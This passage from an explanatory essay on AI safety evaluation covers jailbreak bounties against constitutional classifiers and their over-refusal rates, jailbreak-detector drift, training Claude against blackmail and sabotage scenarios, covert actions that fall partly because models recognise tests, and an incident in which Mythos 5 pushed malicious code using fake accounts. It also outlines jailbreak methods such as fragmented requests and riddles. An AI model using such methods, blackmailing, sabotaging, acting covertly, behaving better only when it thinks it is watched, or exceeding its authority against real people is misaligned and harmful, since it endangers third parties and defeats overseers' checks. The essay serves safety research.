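None of the 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. When the answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, no report got more than five. Many of the best reports exploited the grading instead of the guard, for example with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected terms. A software error made one report seem to succeed completely by showing the answer for up to 128 tokens after the guard had flagged it, and better training examples would not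 have fixed that error.

This guard also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so the result is weak evidence that it could distinguish attacks from harmless requests.

Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version, with more rules for harmless content, more varied examples and new thresholds. They tested it on 5,681 attacks that used techniques and rewritings missing from the training data. The guarded system blocked more than 95% of them, while Claude alone blocked 14%. On 5,000 real conversations, the guard raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. But the human attackers had not targeted this version, so the 2025 evidence on determined attackers and on real users came from different guards.

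### Refusals in place of calibration

For a guard like this, measuring the refusal rate on real traffic takes the place of a full calibration check. The developer only needs to know how many ordinary messages score above the threshold, not whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of harm. This checks the scores only at the threshold, and it requires real traffic because the mix of messages in a training set is artificial.

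When attacks are rare, small differences in the rate at which a guard refuses harmless messages greatly affect the share of its refusals that are correct. Suppose that 10 in every million messages are harmful and the guard catches 95% of them. If it also refuses 0.38% of harmless messages, it blocks about 3,800 of them per million messages, and only one refusal in 400 is correct. If it refuses 0.05%, about one in 54 is correct.

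An average refusal rate can also obscure which users are refused most often. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher may get far more refusals than the average suggests. The refusal rate does not measure how many harmful requests got through. Tail-risk estimation can quantify the danger of a particular request, but the developer would still need to know how often people send it.

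### A guard that reads the question and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix two weaknesses that further attacks exposed in the first design. Some attackers scattered a harmful request across harmless-looking material, such as the functions of a computer program, and told Claude to reassemble it. Others had Claude answer in riddles or replace the names of chemicals with harmless ones. The first design used one classifier for the request and another for the answer, and a classifier that checks the answer without the request may fail to flag a harmful answer written in riddles.

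The repair changed the classifier's input rather than its training data. An "exchange classifier" reads the request together with Claude's answer as Claude writes it. The team found that their standard request classifier could do this without special training. Later versions saved computation by sending only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier. In the final version, a detector that reads Claude's internal activations and uses very little compute selects those exchanges.

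Attackers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. The table shows how many attacks got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
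| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Nobody found a universal jailbreak in about 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version. It had one serious attack, compared with 13 for the first design, but it faced far fewer attempts, so the difference could be due to chance. The three newer systems together had 8 serious attacks in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence of an improvement, although the questions and rewards changed over the same period.

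The effort behind a search matters here, as it did in Go. None of the paid participants found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the bounty programme found one using automated tools and a lot of work.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. The figures are not quite comparable, since the 0.05% is a share of queries and the 0.38% is a share of conversations. More importantly, when Cunningham's team rebuilt the first design, it flagged only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the fall did not come from the new architecture. The 0.05% is good evidence about ordinary use because it comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, in a shadow deployment, where a guard scores real messages without affecting the answers.

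These results show that synthesis from rules can work in practice, but neither team trained a guard on copies of a few real attacks, so the size of its advantage over duplication is unknown.

### How quickly a fixed detector goes out of date

A guard that works this month may fail later as attackers change their methods. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured this with 19,650 harmless messages and about 3,900 jailbreaks dated from February to December 2023. The harmless messages came from real users, but the researchers reconstructed most of the jailbreaks. For each day, they drew ten attacks from a pool of 76 on a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes, and attached a different harmful request to each. About 900 other jailbreaks came mainly from online forums.

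They fine-tuned a small language model on the first month and left it unchanged. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless messages, the model's false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

Weekly retraining almost entirely prevented this. When people labelled every new message, the average false negative rate was 0.3%, compared with 4.2% for the fixed detector. The detector did just as well when it trained on its own labels for the new messages. New jailbreaks appeared gradually and resembled older ones, so most of its labels were right.

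Self-labelling was less reliable when the detector started from only one week of human labels. At a false alarm rate of 0.3%, the self-labelling detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks when retrained weekly and 4.4% when retrained monthly. The fixed detector missed 4.5%, while the detector retrained on human labels missed 0.2%.

Piet and colleagues also tried retraining the detector on only the half of the messages it was least sure about. The retrained detector caught 97.8% of jailbreaks at a 1% false alarm rate, slightly fewer than the fixed detector's 98.0%. Route-planning models and gambling guards also did worse when trained on difficult cases alone.

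The retrained detector did poorly on new kinds of attack. It caught only 14% and 10% of the successful attacks from two programs that write jailbreaks automatically, whose attacks were not in its training data. A second system, which tests what an attack does, caught 79% and 51% of the same attacks. It removes the harmful request from a suspicious message, inserts ten others, and checks whether a language model answers them. The second system was less accurate on familiar jailbreaks, but it could find new failure examples for the detector to train on.

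Most of the data came from only 76 attacks, so a detector could do well by memorising them and recognising each one when it was reused with a new request. That is useful against people who copy popular jailbreaks, but it does little to cover other failure modes. The study also assumes that attackers don't adapt to the detector. About 17% of the messages were jailbreaks, which doesn't reflect how often they occur in real use.

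### Training Claude on cases like the test

Besides guarding a model from outside, developers train the model itself to behave better. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing so. Its tests put Claude in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The experiments mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose initial training took place before Anthropic published these tests, so the data from that training could not have included descriptions of them.

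The obvious remedy was to generate thousands of similar dilemmas and train Claude on transcripts in which it did not misbehave. The table shows Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across the three kinds of test.

| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
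| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advising people on their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the last row, a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, so the examples look much less like the tests. Training on them worked as well as training on dilemmas similar to the tests, with 1/28 as much text.

The difference was clearer in a separate automated audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour there, while the model trained to give advice had the best overall score. A released model showed the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kinds of training.

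Kutasov and colleagues call training on such cases risky because it lowers the test score without much reducing the underlying problem, which also makes the test less useful for finding that problem. The fleet's developer would make the same mistake by training the warning model on hundreds of variations of one crossing and then testing it on that crossing.

Claude wrote the answers in the advice examples and then revised them to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a much broader document than the rules for the guards. Without that revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, so much of the benefit came from the quality of the answers and the reasons they gave, not only from the change of situation.

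The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other tests. Training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting model had not yet been through Claude's usual safety training, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table. The advantage lasted through later reinforcement learning, unlike some of the mathematical skills that Sheikh taught by repetition.

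These comparisons are unusually direct for a commercial model, but Anthropic ran them on its own models with its own tests. The results from released models are harder to interpret. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original tests, in which Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed people up to 96% of the time. However, Haiku 4.5 was trained on similar dilemmas, and later models' training data may have included descriptions of the tests. Anthropic also changed other parts of the models' training at the same time.

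### Fewer covert actions, or better test-taking

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained two models against covert actions such as withholding or distorting information. They used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model written principles and has it reason about them before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, according to eWeek's *AI Might 'Scheme' Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research*.

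The rate fell about thirtyfold, but 0.4% still means one covert action in 250 test cases. If even one such action could be catastrophic, that rate is far too high. The figure also counts a trivial omission the same as a serious deception, so it can't show whether training removed the worst failures or only the mild ones.

The models also often recognised that they were being tested. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought* reports that the researchers found this recognition was one cause of the lower rates, so part of the improvement may appear only in tests. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of the tasks it believes are real and in none that it recognises as tests. If training raises the share of tests it recognises from 20% to 95%, the measured rate falls from 8% to 0.5%, even though its behaviour in real use has not changed.

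Newer models may be more prone to this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures for the share of audit transcripts in which a model's internal activations linked awareness of a test to something it chose to do. The share was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic published these figures without estimating how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

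### Replaying a real incident

A real failure can make a better test than an invented one, because a model has already behaved that way. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several models a cybersecurity challenge with internet access on and some safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of the ten came from Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 of the runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code, but no harm resulted.

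In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less prominent problems.

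Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but AISI (2026) found that they also more often said they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The attack rates alone can't show which explanation is right, because both predict fewer attacks.

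Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. It improved behaviour in the study of covert actions, whereas Mythos 5 justified an attack by describing the situation as a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's output describes the situation as simulated. Good behaviour accompanied by such a description is weaker evidence of safety.

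A researcher could separate the two explanations by changing only what the newer models believe about the situation. The researcher could tell them that the target is a real person with no part in the test, and check whether they believe it. If they still attacked less often than Mythos 5 when they believed the target was real, better training would be the more likely explanation.
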